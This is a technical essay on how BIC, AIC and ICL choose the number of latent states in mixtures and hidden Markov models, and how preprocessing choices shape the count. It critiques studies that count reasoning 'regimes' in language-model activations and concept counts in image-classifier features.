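*Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties* (Gassiat and van Handel, 2010) removed the need for an upper limit on K in mixtures whose components have the same known shape and differ only in location. In this setting, if the locations are bounded, any penalty per component that grows faster than $\log\log n$ and more slowly than n is consistent. At 10,000 observations $\log\log n$ is 2.2, while the $\log n$ in BIC is 9.2, so BIC is much heavier than consistency requires. A heavier penalty makes it more likely that a finite sample yields too few components. Analysts can't simply switch to the lightest penalty,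 because its constant may depend on the unknown true distribution.

This result does not cover Gaussian components with unrestricted covariance matrices, a common choice for activations. Their likelihood has no maximum, because a component can shrink onto a single observation. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum variance.

The theory is weaker for HMMs. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (2012) notes that the gain in log-likelihood from a surplus state has no fixed bound, even when comparing one state with two, and that whether BIC is consistent was still an open question. Gassiat and van Handel also described BIC's consistency as unknown, even with a known upper limit on K.

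There are proofs for other penalised likelihoods. *Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models* (2016) lists a 2003 result by Gassiat and Boucheron and a 2009 result by Chambaz, Garivier and Gassiat for Gaussian or Poisson emission distributions, neither of which needs an upper limit on K, but it calls the general problem "widely open". *Penalized estimate of the number of states in Gaussian linear AR* (2008) proves consistency for switching linear models with Gaussian noise, the family that Harrasse and colleagues fitted to reasoning models. This proof applies only if the activations follow a linear rule within each state.

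Yonekura, Beskos and Singh (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models*, proved that BIC is consistent and AIC is not when one HMM is a special case of another. They assume that the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameter in question and that the best parameter value is unique, and they point out that their analysis does not apply to the number of states. The result is more relevant to a choice such as whether to include an extra predictor.

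Chen, Fuh and Kao (2025), in *Determine the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models via Marginal Likelihood*, estimate the marginal likelihood directly instead of using BIC's approximation, and prove that their method is consistent. They still describe the choice of K as not yet satisfactorily solved, especially for Gaussian HMMs whose states have different covariances.

### Why a spare state breaks the derivation of BIC

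A spare state causes difficulty in both mixtures and HMMs because it makes the model singular, meaning that many different parameter values give exactly the same distribution. A mixture component with weight zero can have any mean and covariance, and two identical components can split their weight in any way. In an HMM, a state that the process never enters can have any emission distribution and any transition probabilities out of it.

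Schwarz's derivation assumes that the likelihood has a single peak. After n observations, the parameter values that fit nearly as well as the best one lie within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of it in each direction. With p parameters, the share of the prior in this region shrinks like $n^{-p/2}$. Its logarithm is $-\tfrac{p}{2}\log n$, which is BIC's penalty.

Suppose instead that the data come from a standard Gaussian and the analyst fits

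$$(1-a)\,\mathcal{N}(0,1) + a\,\mathcal{N}(b,1),$$

with a uniform prior on $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The model is exactly right if $a = 0$, whatever $b$ is, and also if $b = 0$, whatever $a$ is. The best values therefore fill two edges of a square. Away from those edges, the divergence from the truth is roughly $(ab)^2/2$, so n observations can't rule out values for which $ab$ is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

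| Observations | Share of the prior with $ab < 1/\sqrt{n}$ | Share within $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a single point |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.0003% |

BIC is based on the last column, which falls by a factor of 100 when the data grow a hundredfold. The relevant share falls by a factor of only seven, so the marginal likelihood of the two-component model is much higher than BIC implies.

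Watanabe's singular learning theory gives the general formula. For large samples, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\log \hat{L} - \lambda \log n + (m-1)\log\log n,$$

plus a remainder that does not grow with n. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is its multiplicity. In a regular (that is, non-singular) model $\lambda = p/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives BIC again. In a singular model $\lambda$ can be much smaller. In the example above it is 1/2, with $m = 2$, whereas BIC uses 1.

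The gap widens quickly with the dimension. A spare Gaussian component for 10-dimensional vectors adds 66 parameters, including its weight. With 10,000 observations, BIC subtracts about 304 units of log-likelihood for it. But setting the weight to zero removes the component, whatever the other 65 values are. The learning coefficient therefore rises by at most 1/2, and the part of the true penalty that grows with n rises by at most about 5.

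BIC correctly rejects a component that is really spare, but it penalises a component too heavily when it is only nearly spare, because it is small or lies close to another one. At realistic sample sizes, the likelihood for a model with such a component still has a long, flat ridge, and BIC subtracts the full penalty as if the likelihood had a sharp peak. With enough data, the ridge shrinks to a peak and the full penalty becomes appropriate.

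Watanabe's formula can't replace BIC directly, because $\lambda$ depends on the true number of components, which is what the analyst wants to find. Drton and Plummer (2017), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, found a way around this circularity. Let $Q_{Kj}$ be the estimated marginal likelihood of the K-component model if the truth has $j$ components, so that

$$Q_{Kj} = \hat{L}_K \, n^{-\lambda_{Kj}} (\log n)^{m_{Kj}-1}.$$

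Their singular BIC averages these values over every $j$ up to K, and weights each $j$ by the estimated marginal likelihood $M_j$ of the model with $j$ components. If all orders are equally plausible beforehand, this gives

$$M_K = \frac{\sum_{j \le K} M_j \, Q_{Kj}}{\sum_{j \le K} M_j}.$$

$M_K$ appears on both sides, but the analyst can solve for $M_1$, then $M_2$, and so on. Each step is a quadratic equation with one positive solution.

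Because $\lambda$ never exceeds $p/2$, the singular BIC never penalises a model more than BIC does. Its lighter penalty should help where BIC misses real components, but under misspecification it should let in surplus states at smaller sample sizes than BIC would. Computing it also requires the learning coefficients, or bounds on them, which mathematicians have to derive separately for each family of models.

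### Simulations with a known number of states

Khalil and Leung (2026), in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, tested BIC on HMMs of the correct form. Their simulated states had Gaussian emissions with means at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a shared standard deviation that set how much they overlapped. They generated 100 data sets per condition, each with 2,000 observations for three states or 10,000 for eight, and ran EM from 75 random starts for each K. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which BIC chose the true number of states.

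| Probability of staying in a state | 3 states, SD 0.3 | 3 states, SD 0.5 | 3 states, SD 0.8 | 8 states, SD 0.3 | 8 states, SD 0.5 | 8 states, SD 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as of moving to any other state | 100 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 100 | 16 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

BIC can choose the correct number of states even when neighbouring states overlap heavily, as they do at a standard deviation of 0.8. At that standard deviation, it chose correctly every time when the process had a 0.95 probability of staying in the same state at each step, because the surrounding steps then help to identify the state. It never chose correctly when each step's state was independent of the last.

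The threshold formula explains the failures with three independent states and a standard deviation of 0.5. Merging two neighbouring states into one wider Gaussian lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.01 nats per observation in those states, or 13 nats in total. BIC requires a gain of about 27 nats to add the third state. AIC requires only 7, so it would probably have kept the third state.

With eight true states, when BIC was wrong it almost always chose too few. Its choice was 1.71 states too low on average, and the average size of its error was 1.74. The penalty is a less likely explanation for the scores of 46% and 51% with well-separated states, because an eighth state should improve the fit by much more than BIC requires. The search may have missed the best eight-state fit, even with 75 starts.

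Khalil and Leung also applied BIC to 825,336 observations from a day of Microsoft share orders, and it chose 30 states, the most they tried. BIC had chosen too few states in their simulations, but for this real data the Gaussian HMM is presumably wrong and the sample is very large.

BIC can fail even more completely when each observation carries little information. In *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, DeDeo (2016) fitted HMMs to the edit histories of 62 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, using only whether each edit reverted the page to an earlier version. AIC chose eight states for the page on God, which had 10,731 edits. DeDeo then generated 96 new series of the same length from the fitted eight-state model and tried to recover the number of states from them.

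BIC always chose fewer than eight states. AIC chose eight in 45.8% of the series, nine in 9.3%, and too few in about 45%. An HMM with K states and a two-valued observation has K² free parameters, not counting the initial distribution. Going from seven states to eight therefore adds 15 parameters, for which BIC requires a log-likelihood gain of about 70 and AIC requires 15. Separating states that differ mainly in which states follow them may not improve the prediction of a yes-or-no outcome by that much.

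Earlier simulation studies had found that both criteria worked well, and that when they failed, BIC chose slightly too few states and AIC slightly too many. DeDeo notes that those studies used much smaller models and about a tenth of the data. The Wikipedia test is also limited because all 96 series came from one fitted model, and some of that model's eight states may have been very hard to distinguish. But agent traces can pose a similar problem if an analyst reduces each step to one of a few symbols. DeDeo chose AIC for the main analysis and found that fixing the number of states at twelve led to the same conclusions.

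With only a few states, the criteria can do reasonably well. Baker, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning diffusion coefficients, kinetic parameters, and the number of underlying states*, studied protein molecules that switch between faster and slower movement on a membrane. On simulated paths of 1,000 steps, AIC identified the number of states correctly in 81.5% of trials with HMMs, and BIC in 83%. With mixture models, AIC was correct in 73.5% of trials and BIC in 72.5%. The candidates had only one, two or three states, which somewhat inflates these percentages because neither criterion could choose too many states for a three-state path.

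On real paths of the protein PDK1, both criteria selected two states for nearly all the molecules. Earlier experiments had suggested three: the protein moving alone, and the protein attached to a partner that sits either shallowly or deeply in the membrane. Baker and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the analysis can't separate the two attached states, because their diffusion coefficients are similar (0.41 and 0.17 square micrometres per second, against 1.7 for the protein alone). For one molecule, two and three states had equal BIC scores, and the three-state fit gave values close to those measured before. The earlier experiments therefore suggest that the criteria chose too few states.

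When states overlap, ICL is much more likely than BIC to choose too few. Pohle and colleagues added two simulations to the eight described earlier, both with three true states and a correctly specified gamma HMM. The first had 1,000 observations, mean distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a 0.9 probability of staying in a state. ICL chose two states in 64% of runs, while BIC chose three in 98%. The second had 2,000 observations, mean distances of 1, 3 and 5.5, and a 0.8 probability of staying in a state. ICL chose two states in 62% of runs, while BIC chose three in every run. AIC chose four states in 41% of runs in the first simulation and 46% in the second.

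ICL penalises uncertain assignments even when both states are real. Pohle and colleagues point out that resting and foraging animals can move similarly, so an analyst shouldn't report the number of states ICL selects as the number of behaviours.

Sample size and how long the process stays in each state also affect which criterion does best. In simulations based on HMMs for seismic tremor, AIC and BIC were both unreliable in some conditions, and a version of BIC with an adjusted penalty sometimes did better.

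### Rare states in many dimensions

A typical model of activations has more parameters per state than any of these simulations, and BIC seems most likely to miss a real state in such a model. Suppose a real state, such as a failure loop, accounts for 1% of the roughly 40,000 transitions in the 40-dimensional mixture described earlier. BIC would favor adding this state only if it raised the log-likelihood by more than about 4,560 nats, so the 400 observations would have to contribute more than 11 nats each on average.

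If the rare state has the same covariance as the main cluster, its centre must be nearly six standard deviations away to be selected as a separate state under BIC, and about four under AIC. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because the main cluster can widen to cover part of the rare state. Using BIC may also split a large cluster that is only slightly non-Gaussian, since a small gain in fit on each of 20,000 observations can add up to more than a large gain on each of 400. The model with the chosen K can therefore include surplus states and still leave out a real one.

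The table shows the direction in which each criterion tends to err. Entries in italics are inferences from the penalties, and the others are based on the simulations in this section and the previous one.

| Circumstance | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, well-separated states | Often too many | Usually right | Usually right |
| Correct model, overlapping states, long stays | Too many in almost half of runs | Usually right | Usually too few |
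| Correct model, overlapping states, short stays | *Too few less often than BIC* | Too few | *Too few* |
| Correct model, many states, little information per observation | Right or too few | Too few | *Too few* |
| Wrong model, large sample | Too many | Too many, and more as the sample grows | Too many if the surplus state is well separated |
| Wrong model, small sample or many parameters per state | *Either direction* | *Either direction, but lower than AIC* | *Too few, unless the states are well separated* |

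## How the preparation of activations sets the count

Adding a latent state improves BIC if it improves the fit by more than $(\Delta p \log n)/(2n)$ nats per observation, where $\Delta p$ is the number of added parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. Before fitting, analysts set $\Delta p$ by choosing the number of dimensions and the shape of the covariance matrices, and set $n$ by choosing the unit of analysis and which data sets to pool. These choices, and any filtering, also change how much an extra state can improve the fit. Two analysts can therefore start from the same activations, apply BIC correctly and report different values of K.

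### Dimensions and covariance matrices

Activations usually have thousands of dimensions, so most analysts first use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which the data vary most. They then choose the shape of the covariance matrices in the Gaussian mixture. A full covariance matrix lets a mixture component tilt in any direction, while a diagonal one only lets it stretch along the axes. The table shows the penalty for each additional component when the mixture is fitted to 40,000 observations.

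| Dimensions kept | Added parameters, full | Gain per observation BIC requires, full | Added parameters, diagonal | Gain per observation BIC requires, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.009 | 21 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 861 | 0.11 | 81 | 0.011 |
| 2,048 | 2,100,225 | 278 | 4,097 | 0.54 |

Suppose two equally common states differ only in their mean along one direction. If the analyst keeps just that direction, BIC separates the states once their means are about 1.2 standard deviations apart. If the analyst also keeps nine dimensions that carry no information about the state, and fits full covariance matrices, the means must be about 2 standard deviations apart. With 39 such dimensions, they must be about 3.5 apart. In 2,048 dimensions no realistic difference is large enough, because the second component would have to raise the log-likelihood by 11 million.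 BIC can therefore appear to divide the same activations into too many states in 10 dimensions and too few in 2,048.

*Uncertainty-Aware PCA for Arbitrarily Distributed Data Modeled by Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) reports that BIC was unstable in the original high-dimensional space because its penalty term dominated the score. The paper instead chooses K after PCA and then fits that number of components in the original space. This makes BIC usable, but the chosen K still depends on how many dimensions the analyst keeps.

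Keeping more dimensions does not always lower K, because the new dimensions can contain structure that another component would describe. With full covariance matrices, the penalty for adding a component grows with the square of the number of dimensions, while the gain in fit usually grows at most linearly, so the penalty eventually exceeds the gain. With diagonal matrices, both can grow at about the same rate, so K may keep rising. PCA can also merge two real states, because it drops the directions with the least variance, and the states may differ mainly in one of those.

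*BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (Haket and Daniels, 2024) shows that using too few dimensions can hide differences between clusters. Haket and Daniels clustered the activations of BERT, an older language model, for 24 words in recorded British conversations. They chose K and the number of principal components together, using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. For "duty", agreement between 1,000 fits from different random starts was 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement) in the chosen number of dimensions, but 0.79 in two dimensions. "Marriage" received nine clusters, but only those for same-sex marriage and the opera *The Marriage of Figaro* were clearly separate on a two-dimensional map. "Planet" received four clusters, though Haket and Daniels found six uses of the word when they read the passages. The chosen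 K also varied with how many surrounding tokens they gave BERT.

The choice between full and diagonal covariance matrices greatly affects the parameter count. *From Data to Program* (2026) gives 1,010 parameters for a diagonal mixture with 10 components in 50 dimensions and 13,260 for a full one. Diagonal matrices tend to raise K, partly because each component adds fewer parameters and partly because they can't represent correlations within a state. These correlations can remain after PCA, which removes correlation only over the data set as a whole. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 within a state, a diagonal Gaussian loses 0.14 nats for each observation in that state. Splitting the state into several diagonal components recovers part of this loss, and in 40 dimensions BIC requires an average gain of only 0.011 nats per observation for each new component.

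*Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering* (Chandra, Canale and Dunson, 2020) proves that the choice of covariance can determine the number of clusters, whatever the true groups are. The proof holds the number of observations fixed and lets the number of dimensions grow. In the limit, under mild conditions on the data and standard priors, a Bayesian mixture puts every observation in one cluster if each cluster has its own full covariance matrix, and gives every observation its own cluster if all clusters share one covariance matrix. These results concern full Bayesian posteriors rather than BIC, and they hold only in the limit, but Chandra and colleagues conjecture from simulations that the problem can appear quickly as dimensions are added. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) proves a similar result for binary data,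 which would include a trace that records each step as a list of yes-or-no properties.

### Tokens, sentences and layers as observations

Moving from sentences to tokens gives many more observations and usually a higher K. Some of the extra states may be real but too short to show at the sentence level, while others may describe grammar. Carson and Reisizadeh chose sentences because they found that activations mostly made small, noisy jumps from token to token, which they attribute mainly to syntax, and far larger jumps from sentence to sentence.

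Using tokens as data points also causes a statistical problem, because neighbouring activations resemble each other but BIC treats them as independent evidence. Suppose an analyst fits a mixture with full covariance matrices to 2,000 sentences in 40 dimensions. BIC accepts another component if it improves the log-likelihood by 1.6 nats per sentence. The analyst then replaces each sentence with 20 of its tokens, which in the worst case all have nearly the same activation. Each sentence now counts 20 times in the likelihood, but $\log n$ only rises from 7.6 to 10.6. BIC would therefore accept a component that gained only 0.11 nats per sentence in the original data, even though the tokens add almost no information. AIC has the same problem, since its penalty does not depend on $n$.

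An HMM only partly solves this, because it still assumes conditional independence. A switching linear model, which relaxes that assumption, does better.

Pooling layers also produces correlated observations, since each layer adds its output to the running sum it receives. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) took the activation at the first token of each reasoning step, at every layer, and sorted these vectors into what they call regimes. They fitted a separate mixture for each kind of step, using 128 principal components and diagonal covariance matrices. In their main example, a 28-layer model wrote about 8,500 steps in which it expressed doubt or checked its work, giving about 240,000 vectors across all layers. Under BIC, another mixture component would need to raise the log-likelihood by 0.007 nats per vector, compared with 0.14 if they had used only one layer.

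Chang and colleagues instead chose K by the silhouette score, which does not automatically rise with the number of observations. They used six regimes in this example. The score can only be computed for two or more clusters, so it cannot show that there is only one. They also subtracted each layer's mean and equalised the layers' scales before fitting. Without these steps, the regimes would probably have reproduced the layers. Some regimes still seem partly to mark depth, since two of the six never appeared at the last layer in steps that state a final answer.

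Near-copies can be averaged so that they don't count as separate observations. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits an HMM to the weights of networks trained on successive windows of drifting data. It trains ten networks per window, each from a different random seed, and averages them into one observation. Entering all ten separately would have multiplied the evidence for every extra state by up to ten. The study also checks that the number of states chosen by BIC is close to the number beyond which held-out likelihood improves little.

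### Carson and Reisizadeh's four regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh's four regimes depend on most of these choices. They pooled about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight language models answering standard question sets, and used roughly 40,000 transitions, or about four per trace. They recorded the final-layer activation after each sentence, removed the smallest jumps and kept 40 principal components, which account for about half of the variance. They then fitted a mixture to the residuals, which are the differences between the activations and the single linear rule's predictions. They reported only that "BIC/AIC" suggest K = 4 for this mixture.

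They give no criterion values or curve, and they do not say how many components they tried. The range matters because a criterion that keeps improving as K grows will select the largest K tried. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) uses BIC to group the prompts that a method for removing concepts from an image generator should target. It takes K from a small set of candidates and enlarges the set for more varied targets, so the analyst's expectation about the number of groups limits the choice of K before BIC is applied.

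The values would also show whether AIC and BIC really agreed. With full covariance matrices, BIC can choose four components only if the fourth raised the log-likelihood by more than about 4,560, and AIC can choose four only if the fifth raised it by less than 861. So if both chose four, the gain must have fallen by a factor of more than five between the fourth component and the fifth. Such a drop would be good evidence that four is special. It would also be surprising, because AIC usually chooses more states than BIC when the model is misspecified and there is this much data.

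The switching model had a higher held-out R² (share of variance explained) than the single linear rule, 0.68 against 0.51, which supports switching but not the number four. In a separate comparison, the four-state model reached 0.74 and a one-state model in the same 40 dimensions reached 0.58. This doesn't support the number four either, because Carson and Reisizadeh did not report scores for two, three, five or six states. A switching model can also beat a single linear rule when there are no discrete states, since several straight pieces approximate a smooth curve better than one line does.

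Pooling transitions from eight models could have created some of the regimes. Suppose all 40,000 transitions came from two models in equal numbers, and one model's residuals had twice the variance of the other's in each of the 40 directions. Two components would then fit better than one by at least 0.48 nats per transition, more than four times the improvement BIC requires, even if neither model ever switched between states. Pooling models whose activations have different scales would also produce several peaks in the histogram of residual lengths, which Carson and Reisizadeh take as a sign of distinct regimes. They mention normalised units without defining them, and they do not explain how they put the models into a common space, although the models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

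The paper's transfer tests show that the dynamics differ a lot between language models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B solving the arithmetic problems in GSM-8K had an R² of 0.73 on that task, and 0.65 when Llama-2-70B answered the general-knowledge questions in StrategyQA. On Mistral-7B, its R² was 0.48 for GSM-8K and 0.37 for StrategyQA. A table of how often each regime occurs in each language model would help to show whether the regimes are phases of reasoning or families of models, but the paper doesn't include one.

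Pooling probably does not explain all of the switching. In a case study, Carson and Reisizadeh used misleading prompts to push two models towards false beliefs and scored each model separately. On Llama-2-70B, a switching model with three states had an R² of 0.72, while the single-rule models had at most about 0.45. The three states were also easier to interpret, because they matched low, intermediate and high scores on a direct question about the false belief. This data set had about 150,000 steps, so BIC's threshold per step for adding a state was lower than in the main analysis, yet K was three instead of four. Forty principal components held 87% of the variance in this data set. The two values of K describe different data, and neither is a general number of reasoning states.

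Removing the small jumps could have raised or lowered K. If an analyst deletes every value within half a standard deviation of the mean from a one-dimensional Gaussian, the remaining 62% form two humps. A two-component mixture then gains at least 0.19 nats per remaining observation, hundreds of times what BIC requires at 40,000 observations. The effect is probably much weaker in Carson and Reisizadeh's data, because few points in a 40-dimensional Gaussian lie near its centre and the mixture describes residuals instead of the jumps themselves. But they do not say how many transitions they removed. If the small jumps formed their own state, such as a model restating what it has just written, removing them would have lowered K.

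### Counting the concepts in one feature

When the data are reduced to a single dimension, each extra component adds very little to the BIC penalty. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) used BIC on one-dimensional data to count the concepts that one feature of an image classifier detects. The classifier recognises each class by at most five features, so each feature must be shared by many classes and may respond to unrelated things, such as gulls and sparrows.

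For each feature, they took the correctly classified training images from the classes that use it and recorded how much of each channel in the earlier layers was active. They compressed these records with PCA and then reduced them to one number per image with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the classes. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to these numbers and took the number of components with the lowest BIC as the number of concepts. The average was 2.58 concepts per feature on a data set of 200 bird species and 4.93 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

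An ImageNet feature serves about 100 classes, compared with about 20 for a bird feature, so it may well detect more concepts. It also has far more images, up to about 128,000 compared with 600. Because an extra component adds three parameters, BIC accepts it only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 0.016 nats per image for the birds, but only 0.00014 for ImageNet. With 600 images, a single group could be counted as two components if its skewness is above about 0.44, while with 128,000 images a skewness of 0.04 could be enough. Some of the increase may therefore come from the number of images.

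The next table shows how two Gaussians can imitate one skewed group. The true distribution is a gamma distribution with mean 4, standard deviation 2 and skewness 1. The mixture has one Gaussian with weight 70%, mean 3.1 and standard deviation 1.25, and another with weight 30%, mean 6.1 and standard deviation 1.95.

| Share of observations (%) | Below 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 | Above 8 |
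|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True skewed group | 2 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| One Gaussian | 7 | 9 | 34 | 34 | 14 | 2 |
| Two Gaussians | 3 | 10 | 44 | 26 | 11 | 5 |

The narrow component covers the peak and the wide one covers the long right tail. The mixture's log-likelihood is about 0.067 nats per observation higher than the single Gaussian's. With 600 images, BIC would be about 60 points lower for two components than for one, and with 1,000 images about 110 lower. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that a difference of 10 counts as very strong evidence, and they treat their typical differences of about 100 as further evidence that the features hold several concepts. But one skewed group can produce differences that large, so they are strong evidence only against a single Gaussian.

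Their other experiments show how much the count depends on the input. When they replaced the classifier's own activations with whole-image summaries from DINOv3, a separate vision model, the average number of concepts per feature rose from 2.58 to 6.93 on the birds and from 2.64 to 14.56 on birds and cars combined. Including the final 30% of the layers raised the count, as did keeping more than one LDA direction. Keeping more variance in the PCA step eventually made the count fall sharply. BIC's penalty per component cannot explain that fall, because the mixture model still received one number per image.

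There is good evidence that at least some of the splits are real. On the mixed data set, the method separated bird classes from car classes perfectly without being told which was which. Splitting the features also helped the classifier produce shorter lists of candidate labels at the same guaranteed accuracy. On the birds, a score for unnecessary candidates fell from 2.75 to 1.97 with BIC's 2.58 concepts per feature, to 1.96 with AIC's 3.37, and to 1.95 with the 2.47 found by looking for a bend in the likelihood curve. As with Carson and Reisizadeh's R², the improvement supports having more than one component but gives little reason to prefer one larger number over another. In one feature, two of the three concepts BIC found applied to exactly the same classes, so separating them made no difference to the classifier's predictions.

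## Comparing the number of states in two models

Some errors in K matter less when an analyst compares two language models. If BIC adds two extra states to both, the difference between their state counts is still correct. But the errors cancel only if the two datasets are the same size, have similar noise and were prepared the same way. These conditions rarely hold when each model writes its own text.

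Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with versions specialised for reasoning. Three of the reasoning models were trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The researchers wanted to know whether reasoning training only improves individual steps or also changes how a model organises its reasoning over time. They argued that it does change this organisation, partly because the reasoning models had more latent states.

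### From sentences to a state count

Each model wrote its own solutions to problems from four benchmarks: 7,473 from GSM8K, 4,000 from MMLU-Pro, 800 from SVAMP and 500 from MATH-500. Harrasse and colleagues took the activations at the ends of sentences, one layer at a time, and compressed them with CEBRA. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced this method for recordings of brain activity.

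CEBRA trains a small network (an encoder) to place some pairs of observations close together and others far apart. Here the close pairs were neighbouring sentences in the same trace, and the distant pairs were sentences far apart in a trace or from different problems. Harrasse and colleagues fitted switching linear models to the compressed vectors and took the K with the lowest BIC, using the parameter count given earlier. They write that they chose K "per trajectory", but their formula uses the total number of observations, and they report one K per run. A single trace would usually be far too short to fit several states, each with its own full matrix.

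They summarise how many states a model uses by the effective number of states,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of steps spent in state $k$. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, as Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, explain. Four equally common states give 4. Four states with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.6.

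However, the values in the published table are probably averages of the K that BIC chose, not entropies. For the three smaller pairs, every benchmark average is a multiple of 0.2, as the average of five whole numbers would be, and several are exactly 2 or 3 with no variation between runs. Entropies would almost never have such values. Persistence is the share of steps at which the state stays the same, and TVD (total variation distance) measures how far the transition probabilities are from uniform.

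| Model pair | States, base | States, reasoning | Persistence, base | Persistence, reasoning | TVD, base | TVD, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Harrasse and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently select a larger K. The reasoning model does have more states on average in all four pairs, but for Llama-8B the difference is 0.05 states. Across the 16 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the reasoning model had more states in 12, the same number in one and fewer in three. Those three are all from the Llama-8B pair, where the reasoning model's average is higher only because of MATH-500.

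The paper calls the rise in TVD its most consistent result, but TVD depends on persistence and the number of states, K. If a model that leaves a state is equally likely to enter any of the others, TVD equals persistence minus 1/K. This reproduces all eight TVD values in the table to within 0.02. For Qwen-1.5B, persistence hardly changed, so the rise in TVD from 0.39 to 0.61 comes almost entirely from the larger K. For Llama-8B, the rise comes from higher persistence. The TVD values are therefore not separate evidence that the number of states is meaningful.

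### Unequal amounts of text

Both models in a pair answered the same problems, but Harrasse and colleagues do not report how many sentences each model wrote or how long the traces were. Reasoning models usually write much more than non-reasoning models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on tasks such as adding and sorting numbers. Phi-4 used 379 tokens per answer on average, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model of the same size, used 6,781. The smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 292 tokens, and its reasoning version averaged 3,172.

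Suppose the base model writes 5 sentences for each GSM8K problem and the reasoning model writes 50. That gives about 37,000 sentences from the base model and 374,000 from the reasoning model. The paper doesn't give the number of dimensions after compression, but with eight dimensions, a fourth state adds 114 parameters. BIC adds this state if it improves the fit by 0.016 nats per sentence for the base model, or 0.002 for the reasoning model. A state that improves the fit by 0.005 nats per sentence in both models would therefore be added only for the reasoning model. Because K grows with n when the state model is wrong, a tenfold difference in the amount of text could plausibly produce the gaps of 2.7 and 2.8 states in the two smaller Qwen pairs.

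Some of the other results fit this explanation. Harrasse and colleagues report how much better the switching model predicts the next vector than a single linear rule does. In all six settings for which they give both figures (the three smaller pairs on GSM8K and MATH-500), the gain in R² was larger for the base model. For Llama-8B on MATH-500, it was 0.116 for the base model and 0.042 for the reasoning model, even though BIC chose more states for the reasoning model. One would expect this if the reasoning model had a lower threshold per sentence. It isn't proof, because states that differ only in their noise can also raise the likelihood, and R² doesn't measure differences in noise.

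The study also trained Llama-8B on 100,000 reasoning traces and counted its states during training. In the first quarter of training, the number of states rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. A model probably learns to write longer solutions early in such training, so this increase needs a control for solution length more than any other result in the study.

Other results are harder to explain by the amount of data alone. GSM8K has nine times as many problems as SVAMP, yet BIC chose 6.6 states for the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K and 7.4 on SVAMP. If the reasoning version of Llama-8B wrote much more than the base version, its K should have risen on more than one benchmark. The base model may also have written a lot, because base models sometimes keep writing after the answer. Without sentence counts, we can't tell how much of the difference in K comes from reasoning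 training and how much from longer text.

### Separate embeddings

The main comparison also uses a separate CEBRA encoder for each model. Two CEBRA runs can produce embeddings that match only after a linear transformation, and Schneider and colleagues fit one before measuring agreement. An invertible linear transformation does not affect the choice of K, because it shifts the log-likelihood of every switching linear model by the same amount. But encoders can also differ nonlinearly, so dynamics that are linear in one embedding can be nonlinear in another. BIC may then select several states to approximate the nonlinear dynamics.

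The encoder can also change measured persistence. Harrasse and colleagues prove that if decoding assigns the wrong state with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured persistence can fall below true persistence by up to $2\varepsilon$. Two models with a true persistence of 0.85 could therefore have measured values as low as 0.81 and 0.65 if the error rates were 2% and 10%. Their encoders seem to have suited the reasoning models better. CEBRA should outperform PCA in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models, but in only 4 of 16 for base models, according to a criterion they derived. They report that the difference between base and reasoning models remains when they use PCA instead, so CEBRA probably isn't its only cause.

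They also tested how well the rules fitted to one model predict the other's activations. Replacing a reasoning model's rules with the base model's lowered R² by 25.1% on average, while replacing the base model's rules with the reasoning model's lowered it by 17.4%. They interpret this as evidence that reasoning training adds structure to what the base model already has. But rules fitted to more text, or with more states, could also transfer better.

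### What remains when K is fixed

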